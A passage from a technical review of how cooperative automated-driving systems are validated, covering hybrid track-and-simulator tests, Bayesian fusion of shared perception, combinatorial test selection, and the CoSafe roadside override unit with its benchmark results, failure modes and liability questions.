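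This arrangement tested real brakes and a real radio, but not perception. The simulator supplied the positions of the other vehicles, so no camera or lidar had to find them.

The researchers chose the track cases mainly by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Because jerk measures comfort, this choice excluded some dangerous cases. In the simulator, the Zoe drove through a red light when the message was 2 seconds late. The researchers left that case out because it fell outside their comfort analysis, and tested the 1-second delay on the track.

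The Swedish research institute RISE matched tests to equipment more systematically in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies SUNRISE to a truck reversing into a loading dock. RISE compared what each test needed with what each test environment could reproduce. For example, a simulator could not reproduce lens flare from low sun well enough, so camera tests in that light needed real equipment. By the same reasoning, VEDECOM would have needed real roadside cameras to test whether its system detects cars.

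### What the Zoe did

The car ran another red light in simulation. It was travelling at 50 km/h, 45 metres from the line, when the light turned amber. It needed 3.2 seconds to reach the line, but the amber lasted only 3 seconds. The driving software assumed a 5-second amber, which is more common outside dense cities, and drove on. The car could have stopped by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, even after half a second's delay. A manufacturer could fix this by having the software read the length of the amber from the messages, or by limiting the ODD to junctions with a longer amber.

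The violation after the 2-second delay is harder to explain. At 30 km/h, the Zoe covers 17 metres during the delay. If the light changed when the Zoe was 30 metres from the line, it still had 13 metres left, enough to stop by braking at 2.6 metres per second squared. It braked more than twice as hard for the car with priority. The decision rule may therefore have contributed to the violation as much as the delay did.

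On the track, the Zoe made the same decisions as in the simulator. When each event began, its speed differed from the simulated value by less than 2 km/h and its distance by less than 3 metres. VEDECOM considers this strong agreement, but 3 metres is a lot when the other car is 10 metres away. In the two scenarios with other cars, the final stopping positions differed by 2.1 and 3.7 metres, partly because the track system triggered the other car earlier and partly because the simulated Zoe braked about 1 metre per second squared less sharply than the real one at low speed. The braking error at least makes the simulator pessimistic.

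The Zoe was travelling at about 20 km/h when the car without priority pulled out, and the Zoe hit it. The paper calls this collision unavoidable but reports that the Zoe avoided it in three of four runs, so the outcome may have depended on small differences in timing. Four runs are too few to estimate the collision rate precisely, since one collision in four is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 81%.

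### Coverage and the decision

SUNRISE asks testers to show how much of the relevant range of situations they have covered. RISE set coverage targets and stopping rules in advance, then simulated 200 starting positions and tested 17 with a model truck. VEDECOM says it analysed coverage to explore only the interesting combinations, but does not report what share of situations it covered.

To pass, the Zoe had to make the decision that each scenario called for, change its decision at most once, and decide within its 40-millisecond control cycle. It also had to stay within limits for stopping position, control delay and comfort. It met all of them except the comfort limits in the collision scenario. VEDECOM declared all five scenarios validated, including that one, because the impact was minor.

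This verdict is too generous about safety. A red-light violation is a reason to change the software or the ODD, yet neither of the two violations counted against the result. The paper is better evidence that the method can be carried out. RISE presents its own study, in which the truck sometimes left its safety zone, as a demonstration of the process and not a finished safety case.

### A fusion module at a roundabout

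Researchers at the Institute of Communication and Computer Systems in Athens tested combining reports from several partners, which VEDECOM left out. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) divide a roundabout into small cells and estimate the probability that each is occupied. The estimate starts at 50%, and their module updates it with Bayes' rule whenever a partner that can see the cell reports it as occupied or free. Partners that cannot see the cell do not affect the estimate.

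The update needs two figures for every partner: how often it detects something that is there, and how often it reports something that is not. Suppose these are 90% and 5%. One report of an occupied cell changes the odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which gives a probability of 95%. A report of a free cell multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105. If one partner sees a pedestrian and two others miss her, the result is:

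18 × 0.105 × 0.105 = 0.20, or a probability of 17%

If the other two partners actually miss 40% of pedestrians there, perhaps because a hedge partly hides them, the correct factor for each of their reports is 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42, and the probability is 76%. The same three messages can therefore mean that the road is probably clear or probably blocked, depending on error rates that the module takes as known. The module also assumes that the partners' errors are independent.

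In the tests, the share of the roundabout visible to the module was 260% larger with six cooperating vehicles than with one. The share of occupied cells it detected rose from 82% to 94% when every vehicle had an accurate position estimate. The module reset its estimates to 50% at every time step, so it kept no record of a pedestrian who had briefly disappeared from view.

*Towards Collective Perception Hybrid Testing in a Roundabout Scenario with AVs* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for the hybrid trial, in which a real Renault Twizy drives among simulated vehicles. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same institute's later test of the module on a track with two T-junctions. Two of the three real cars sent lists of detected objects, which the module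 turned into a map, but the accuracy figures come only from the simulator.

With position errors of typically 2 metres, the module found about the same share of occupied cells with three vehicles as with six, so additional partners no longer helped. The visible area hardly changed, which Bolovinou and colleagues take as a sign that the method is robust. But a cell counts as visible even if the partner places the objects in it wrongly, so a large visible area is weak evidence that the map is right.

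| Test | Real parts | What it measured | What it could not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEDECOM's intersections | Car, roadside unit, traffic light | Decisions, braking, collisions | Missed or misplaced objects |
| Athens roundabout | One car in the planned set-up | Visible area, occupied cells found | Radio loss, effect on driving |
| Athens T-junctions | Three cars and their messages | That the whole chain runs; accuracy in the simulator only | Accuracy with real cars, effect on driving |

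No test examines how an error by a real partner's detector affects a driving decision. In the earlier simulation study, misleading errors caused collisions by affecting driving decisions.

### What a test of one vehicle leaves out

A simulator that drops each radio message independently at random underestimates how often long gaps occur. If a partner sends ten messages a second and 10% are lost independently, the chance of losing a given five in a row is 1 in 100,000. A lorry that blocks the signal for half a second removes all five. To check the simulated radio, testers can drive real cars past such obstructions and compare the gap lengths and average loss with the simulator's.

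VEDECOM reports that almost all of the Zoe's status messages reached the simulator over the internet, with an average delay of at most 142 milliseconds. The Zoe's safety depended on the messages it received from the roadside unit, but the paper gives no such figures for those.

The simulation has to include the delay at every step from the partner's sensor to the ego vehicle's brakes. VEDECOM says its control software tolerates about 200 milliseconds, beyond which the car's control may start to oscillate. An average delay of 142 milliseconds does not show how often the delay exceeds 200, so testers need to compare the longest delays in the simulation with those on the road. The test equipment can also add delay. In Athens, simulator slowdowns changed the timing between runs.

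VEDECOM's roadside unit sent 25 object messages a second, while the European standard allows at most ten. A standard unit would therefore give the Zoe data up to 100 milliseconds old before any radio delay, compared with 40 milliseconds for VEDECOM's unit.

Simulators usually add random error to the position each partner reports. Near tall buildings, real satellite positioning errors can persist in one direction for many seconds, so averaging over time does not remove them. Bolovinou and colleagues plan to replace the simulated error with errors measured on a real car, using a positioning system accurate to centimetres as the reference.

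Cieszynski (2024) points out in *Standardisation of Vehicle Simulation Interfaces for VTE* that a scene that looks realistic on a screen may be wrong for lidar and radar. In *Collective Perception Virtual Safety Validation in Urban Environments*, Bolovinou, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose comparing partners' simulated detection errors with those of an equipped vehicle on a proving ground. For a roadside camera, the comparison should be made at the actual junction, because a hedge there may be the main cause of missed pedestrians.

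A model of a detector's errors applies to one version of the detector. When the detector is updated, the best check is to run the new version on the same recordings as the old one and see whether the error model still fits. VEDECOM could put identical driving software in the simulator and the car because it controlled both. A carmaker seldom has a rival's software, so it must rely on results that the rival supplies.

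### Counting the mixes of partners

Suppose there are 10 kinds of partner, each a combination of sensors and software version, and up to 4 are present at a junction. The number of possible mixes is:

1 + 10 + 55 + 220 + 715 = 1,001

There are 1,001 possible mixes of zero to four partners, so running VEDECOM's 36 combinations with each mix would take 36,036 tests. They would take 25 days in a simulator at one minute each, or more than a year of continuous testing on a track at 15 minutes each. If it also matters which partner stands at which of four places, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 arrangements instead of 1,001.

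Testers can use a much smaller set of mixes if they only require each pair of partner kinds to appear together at least once. Nine mixes of four partners cover every pair of different kinds, and five more cover pairs of the same kind. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses similar combinatorial selection to build a minimal set of driving scenarios. But testing all pairs could miss failures that involve three partners, such as when one detects a pedestrian and the other two don't. Covering every combination of three different kinds takes at least 30 mixes. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a more general objection, that combinatorial selection gives no systematic way to decide how much coverage is enough.

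### Worst-case partners and limits on influence

A maker can instead test against a hypothetical worst-case partner, with the largest position error, longest delay and highest miss rate that the maker will accept. If every real partner stays within those bounds, the 1,001 mixes can be reduced to five, containing zero to four worst-case partners. However, the largest error is not always the most dangerous. The ego vehicle may discard a message that is 2 seconds old but act on one that is 0.4 seconds old, so testers also have to try values inside the bounds. Someone must also guarantee the bounds, and today's messages don't include a tested miss rate.

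Limiting what partners may influence reduces the testing work more reliably. If their reports can only make the vehicle slow down gently, as the German Aerospace Center proposes, only false alarms need testing with partners. A fixed limit on this braking also makes the strongest response the same for all 1,001 mixes.

The Athens module would break this rule, because two reports of a free cell can cancel the ego vehicle's own detection. A maker could change the module so that partners' reports raise the probability of an obstacle but never lower it, though this would cause more unnecessary braking. VEDECOM's Zoe could not use this option because it has no perception of its own.

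### Checking partners while driving

Bounds are useful only if the vehicle notices when a partner exceeds them. Antonopoulos and colleagues propose several checks. A partner should not report an object that its sensors could not have seen from its stated position. A partner should report any other partner in its view, and two partners looking at the same cell should agree about it. If one partner contradicts several others, the module treats it as less reliable. This fails when the others share a blind spot, as in the pedestrian example.

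The researchers also recommend judging reliability cell by cell, because one uncertain cell just ahead of the car can matter more than hundreds across the roundabout. A planner could then slow for an uncertain cell on the car's path and ignore uncertain cells elsewhere.

*Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, by Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, describes a monitor that checks the ego vehicle's perception against a shared picture, built from the reports of cars and roadside units that see the same area. If the ego vehicle misses an object in that picture, the monitor can switch to a fallback. The monitor could run in the car, where it would compete for computing power with the system it checks, or at the roadside, where radio delay would slow its response. The researchers had proposed a simulation of the monitor but had not built it when they published.

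Roadside operators can also check their equipment directly. *VALISENS* (Wan, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a German system with sensors at a public junction in Dresden and a second site in Ingolstadt. At Ingolstadt, the project is developing a camera monitor to detect dirt, bad weather and internal faults. The cameras lost little sharpness in early heating and cooling tests, so the monitor focuses on distinct faults rather than slow ageing.

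A monitor that compares each partner with fixed bounds needs testing with 10 kinds of partner. A monitor that compares partners with each other needs testing with all 1,001 mixes, because it can behave differently in each one.

### Retesting after a partner's update

If one of the 10 kinds of partner receives new software, a carmaker that has tested all 1,001 mixes would have to retest the 286 that contain it. Ten such carmakers would have to run 2,860 retests between them. With four updates a year for each kind, each carmaker would face 11,440 retests a year. If some partners keep the old version, the old and new versions count as two kinds, and the total rises to 1,365 mixes.

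The European research call *Scenario-based safety assurance of CCAM and related HMI* (CORDIS) says that vehicles must remain safe throughout their lifetime, and lists V2X and over-the-air software updates as sources of change. It does not specify who should retest the vehicles.

The company that changes the software is in the best position to test the change, because it has both versions and can run them on the same recordings. If receiving carmakers have tested against agreed bounds, the updating company only has to show that its new version stays within them, and the carmakers would retest only when a bound changed. The bounds would need to include separate miss rates for groups such as children and people in wheelchairs, as well as an average.

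The receiving carmaker must still show under the 2026 United Nations regulations that its own vehicle is safe, so it needs the test results before a partner's software update reaches the road. If the carmaker has no contract with the partner's owner or maker, its vehicle must be able to recognise a software version that nobody has tested for it. The European object message describes the sender's sensors but not its software version. Until partners send their software version in a form the receiver can verify, a cautious carmaker would have to assume that any partner's software may have changed since the last test, and use that partner's reports only to slow the vehicle down.

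## A roadside unit that overrides unsafe vehicles

Apart from the garage that guides parked cars, the partners described so far only supply information, and each vehicle plans its own path. Even with better information, two vehicles can choose conflicting paths. CoSafe, a research system from Fudan University in Shanghai, therefore moves part of the planning to a roadside unit, which checks the plans of all the driverless vehicles in its area and replaces the ones it classes as unsafe (Wang, Lu and colleagues, *COSAFE*, 2026).

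### Two cautious cars at a junction

Their example is two driverless cars on crossing paths at a junction without traffic lights. Each car has a safety monitor that stops it when a collision seems likely. Both monitors work as intended, so both cars stop and wait for each other. If they set off again together, the monitors stop them again. One car has to go while the other waits, and a monitor that controls only one car cannot reliably arrange this. Right-of-way rules settle many such cases, but not when, for example, four cars arrive together and each has another on its right.

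ARGUS, a single-vehicle monitor that some of the same researchers built earlier, cut collisions from 296 to 61 on three end-to-end driving systems. But deadlocks, in which vehicles wait for each other in a circle, rose from 14 to 40.

### From upload to override

Each vehicle first runs its own driving system, then sends the unit a feature map and its position, heading, speed, planned path, and next target point or manoeuvre. The unit adds a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights, and features from its own sensors.

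One neural network fuses the feature maps, and another predicts how everything in the scene will move over the next 3 seconds. The software then matches the detected objects to the vehicles that sent messages. For those vehicles it uses the reported position and plan, and for everyone else, such as pedestrians and human drivers, it uses the prediction. It checks for four hazards:

- **Collision:** a vehicle's outline, enlarged by a safety margin, overlaps another road user's at some point in the 3 seconds.
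- **Stop signal:** a vehicle's plan enters the zone of a red light or stop sign without slowing to 0.1 metres per second or less.
- **Deadlock:** vehicles have stood still for a set time without a stop signal, and the paths they planned before stopping block each other in a circle.
- **Stalling:** a vehicle has stood still for that time with no stop signal and nobody in its way.

The unit changes a vehicle's path only if the vehicle fails a check. It starts with a library of typical paths drawn from recordings of expert driving and adapts them to the scene. It discards paths that leave the road or would hit a road user whose path it is not changing, and gives each remaining path a penalty. The penalty is lower for paths that stay close to the vehicle's intended route and away from other road users, and braking always has the highest penalty.

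Suppose car A has a penalty of 0.2 for proceeding and 0.5 for slowing down, car B has a penalty of 0.3 for proceeding and 0.4 for slowing down, and braking has a penalty of 3 for either car. If A would reach the shared stretch of road first, the software gives it priority and stores that order so that it does not change a moment later. Both cars proceeding would cause a collision, so the permitted combination with the lowest total penalty is for A to proceed and B to slow down, at 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The search starts with both cars braking, for a total of 6, and abandons any partial combination whose penalty already equals or exceeds that of the best complete one found so far.

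If no combination works, all the cars involved brake. The software keeps this option even if it predicts that braking would lead to a collision, for example with a human driver close behind, so the fallback is not always safe.

A car that receives a path from the unit follows it without checking it. A car that receives nothing follows its own plan.

### Seven driving systems on 46 routes

Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe in the CARLA simulator on a benchmark called InterDrive. Its 46 routes put two to eight driverless vehicles on overlapping paths, among other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. As in Bench2Drive, the driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Each cell in the table gives the result without CoSafe, then with it.

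| Driving system | Type | Driving score | Collisions | Deadlocks and stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | End-to-end | 71.4 → 92.4 | 21 → 2 | 8 → 1 |
| UniAD | End-to-end | 35.2 → 79.3 | 142 → 12 | 17 → 3 |
| VAD | End-to-end | 30.9 → 81.6 | 133 → 6 | 9 → 5 |
| LMDrive | Uses a language model | 64.5 → 88.3 | 15 → 3 | 34 → 11 |
| CoDriving | Shares perception | 68.0 → 91.8 | 40 → 1 | 8 → 4 |
| CoLMDriver | Vehicles negotiate through a language model | 79.8 → 91.2 | 18 → 6 | 7 → 1 |
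| Autoware | Modular | 42.6 → 78.6 | 2 → 0 | 26 → 5 |

Counting ignored stop signals, violations fell from 492 to 60, or 87.8%. UniAD and VAD caused 62% of the original violations, but violations by the other five systems still fell 82%. The average driving score rose from 56 to 86, or 54%. The reported gain of 70% is the average of the seven systems' percentage gains, so VAD's 164% raises it considerably. Autoware is the clearest example of why caution is not enough. It almost never hit anything, but it completed only 45% of each route on average, which CoSafe raised to 82%.

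Wang and colleagues say that they ran every experiment five times and report averages, but the violation counts are all whole numbers and the success rates all match whole numbers of routes, which would be unlikely for averages of five differing runs. Autoware's success rates also fit 32 routes instead of 46. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

To find out which parts of CoSafe matter, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time, using TCP as the driving system.

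| Version | Driving score | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP without CoSafe | 71.4 | 21 | 4 |
| Complete CoSafe | 92.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the unit's own sensors | 78.4 | 14 | 5 |
| No deadlock or stalling checks | 84.3 | 2 | 9 |
| Each car gets its own best path | 57.3 | 82 | 1 |
| Fixed order of priority | 83.0 | 18 | 2 |
| Random waiting times | 71.8 | 26 | 8 |

The fifth row matters most for safety because it shows that an override can be more dangerous than the plans it replaces. In that test, the unit had the same perception and hazard checks as the complete system but chose each car's path separately, and there were almost four times as many collisions as with no override.

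CoSafe raised the driving score from 55 to 83 and cut violations from 79 to 17 in a mixed fleet, where TCP, LMDrive and UniAD controlled different cars on the same route. The cars planned differently but all used one feature encoder, which real fleets would lack. Carmakers could keep their driving software, as Wang and colleagues intend, but each would have to add a compatible encoder.

### Timing and tests with a real car

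CoSafe takes 80 milliseconds on average per cycle when it intervenes. Wang and colleagues argue that this adds no delay, because the driving systems themselves need at least 169 milliseconds and the unit works in parallel. But the unit checks a car's finished plan, so it can't start until that plan is ready.

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a radio delay of about 9 milliseconds each way on a campus in Tokyo, once the link was established. If CoSafe's link were as fast, an override would arrive about 0.1 seconds after the car's own plan was ready. At 50 km/h, the car covers 1.4 metres in that time. CoSafe coped with longer delays in simulation, but its feature maps may take longer to send than the data sent in Tokyo.

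The Tokyo trial is the closest real-world counterpart to CoSafe. Its roadside unit takes control of every connected car within 25 metres of the junction, even if the car's plan is safe. In the comparison runs, the unit shared what it detected and each car planned for itself. With the unit in control, the car stopped 8.5 metres from a pedestrian instead of 3.2, and crossed the junction in 12.1 seconds instead of 15.2. But only one car was real, and the other was simulated on the unit's computer. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study, several physical vehicles crossed under roadside control, including one driven by a person, but they were model cars travelling at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

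### A monitor with the same weakness

Wang and colleagues state that CoSafe aims to keep the scene free of the four hazards from one step to the next, provided that shared perception and motion prediction are accurate and tracking error is bounded. Bounded tracking error means that a car stays within a known distance of the path it receives, which engineers can measure on a test track. Accurate perception and prediction are much harder to achieve, and Wang and colleagues do not specify how accurate they must be.

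Like the driving systems it monitors, CoSafe relies on learned components to detect road users and predict their movements. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to imperfect perception. The unit is somewhat independent of the driving systems because it views the junction from a different place and they have their own perception. But if the shared encoder cannot recognise a person in a wheelchair, the data from every car will have the same gap. The safety margin and repeated checks help with small position errors and brief misses, but not when the network misses someone every time.

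The unit also accepts each car's reported position and plan. A car that reports a false plan could make the unit override accurately reporting cars that seem to be in its way.

### False alarms and lost messages

Wang and colleagues counted an intervention as necessary if the same driving system, without CoSafe, committed a violation within the next 3 seconds. By this measure, 84% of interventions were necessary, and CoSafe intervened before 94% of violations.

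About one intervention in six was therefore unnecessary, and the share would probably be higher for a safer driving system. The published rates imply roughly 6 to 17 unnecessary interventions per system, even though violations ranged from 27 to 159. If a system committed only one violation on these routes and CoSafe still intervened unnecessarily six times, only one intervention in seven would be justified.

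Many false alarms would only slow a car down, but the more dangerous ones would make it move. For example, a car might stop because its own sensors detect a child who is missing from the unit's fused map. If nobody else is in the way, the unit classes the car as stalled. Because the unit uses braking only as a last resort, it then looks for a path that gets the car moving, and the car follows that path towards the child.

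Only stop signs and traffic lights count as valid reasons to stand still, so a car waiting beside a school bus or for a police officer's signal could also count as stalled. Waymo's cars made similar mistakes without a roadside unit, but a unit could impose such a mistake on every connected car at the junction.

Lost messages cause a different problem. As with emergency-brake messages, a car can't tell from silence alone that a message was lost. Suppose the unit sends car A through the junction first and tells car B to slow down, but B never gets the message. B follows its own plan, and A, which might have stopped without the unit's instruction, drives into B's path. The unit checks again at the next step, but by then it may be too late to stop A.

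In tests with TCP, CoSafe kept most of its benefit when messages from the unit were late or missing. TCP alone had 21 collisions. With CoSafe, it had 3 when 30% of the messages were lost, 5 when they were delayed by 250 milliseconds, and 6 when they were delayed by 500 milliseconds. But the researchers delayed or dropped only the messages from the unit to the cars. The feature maps sent to the unit always arrived on time, although delayed features caused many of the false detections in the earlier simulation study.

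German law requires a driverless car to bring itself into a minimal-risk state if its radio connection breaks, according to the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2023). This is stricter than CoSafe, where a car that loses its connection keeps driving. That is acceptable only if the car is safe enough without the roadside unit.

### Four classes of cooperation

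FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in a European project's glossary, explains that SAE's J3216 sorts cooperative driving into four classes of increasing cooperation. The table's short descriptions come from that glossary and, for class C, from *Cooperative Driving Automation* (2023), an overview by the consultancy VSI Labs. The last column gives the evidence that each class adds.

| Class | Short description | Example | Additional evidence needed |
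|---|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see" | A roadside unit reports a pedestrian near a crossing | Reports are accurate, recent and genuine |
| B: intent-sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | A traffic light announces its next change | Senders do what they announce, or correct it in time |
| C: agreement-seeking | "Will do this together" | Vehicles agree on the order in which they merge | All have the same agreement, even if a message goes missing, and any of them can safely withdraw |
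| D: prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | A roadside unit assigns paths | Instructions are safe for everyone nearby, and vehicles stay safe if instructions stop |

In classes A and B, the receiving vehicle can ignore the message. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) says that all participants should drive competently whatever the others do. In class D, the vehicle cannot ignore an instruction while it lasts, so the maker cannot rely on its own planner to correct a partner's mistake. CoSafe is in class D, but its roadside unit bases its instructions on class A and B messages, so CoSafe also needs the evidence for those classes.

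How much evidence a maker needs depends on more than the class. The instructions the building sends to cars in the Stuttgart garage also fit class D, but the cars drive slowly on a known site. An object list is only class A, but it needs strong evidence if a vehicle speeds up because of it.

SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) also describes a class D system for motorway-style merging. Its test procedure suits proof-of-concept testing in simulation and on test tracks, but such testing falls well short of showing that the system is safe on public roads.

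### Who answers for a crash

If the unit sends a car through the junction and the car hits a cyclist the unit missed, the car's maker, the unit's operator and the supplier of the fusion network could each blame the others. Wang and colleagues do not discuss liability. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) says that class D relies on an existing understanding between the parties that the vehicle will obey in particular circumstances, and it names transport authorities and fleet operators as possible senders of instructions. Such an understanding does not settle who pays for a crash.

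The EU's parking rules make the car's manufacturer alone responsible for meeting the safety requirements, but manufacturers can't choose the roadside units on every street. Manufacturers could still program their cars to accept commands only from units whose operators have supplied safety evidence and accepted a share of the liability.

German law already covers instructions from outside the vehicle, but assumes that a person gives them. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021) describes the technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off or activate manoeuvres from outside. The vehicle's registered keeper fills this role or delegates it, and must have liability insurance for the supervisor. In February 2026 the German digital industry association Bitkom proposed, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, that companies and other organisations should also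 be able to hold the role. The proposal is meant to make larger fleets practical. It might also allow a city that runs roadside units to be the supervisor, though an automatic unit still could not be one.

The same law forbids a vehicle from carrying out a supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger people, so the vehicle must be able to refuse. CoSafe's cars have no check for this. A maker could add one that compares the unit's path with the car's own detections and brakes if they conflict. This would prevent the crash with the child whom only the car had detected, but not a crash with a cyclist whom neither the car nor the unit had detected.

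A refusal also affects the other cars, because the unit chose their paths assuming that every car would obey. To allow for refusals, it would have to choose paths that stay safe whichever cars brake instead. With eight cars that can each obey or brake, that means checking 2⁸ = 256 outcomes for each set of paths.

After a crash, investigators would need to know whether the car was following its own plan or the unit's. German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store external commands sent to the vehicle, along with transmission delays. These records would show what the unit commanded, but investigators would also need the unit's sensor data and software version to find out why.
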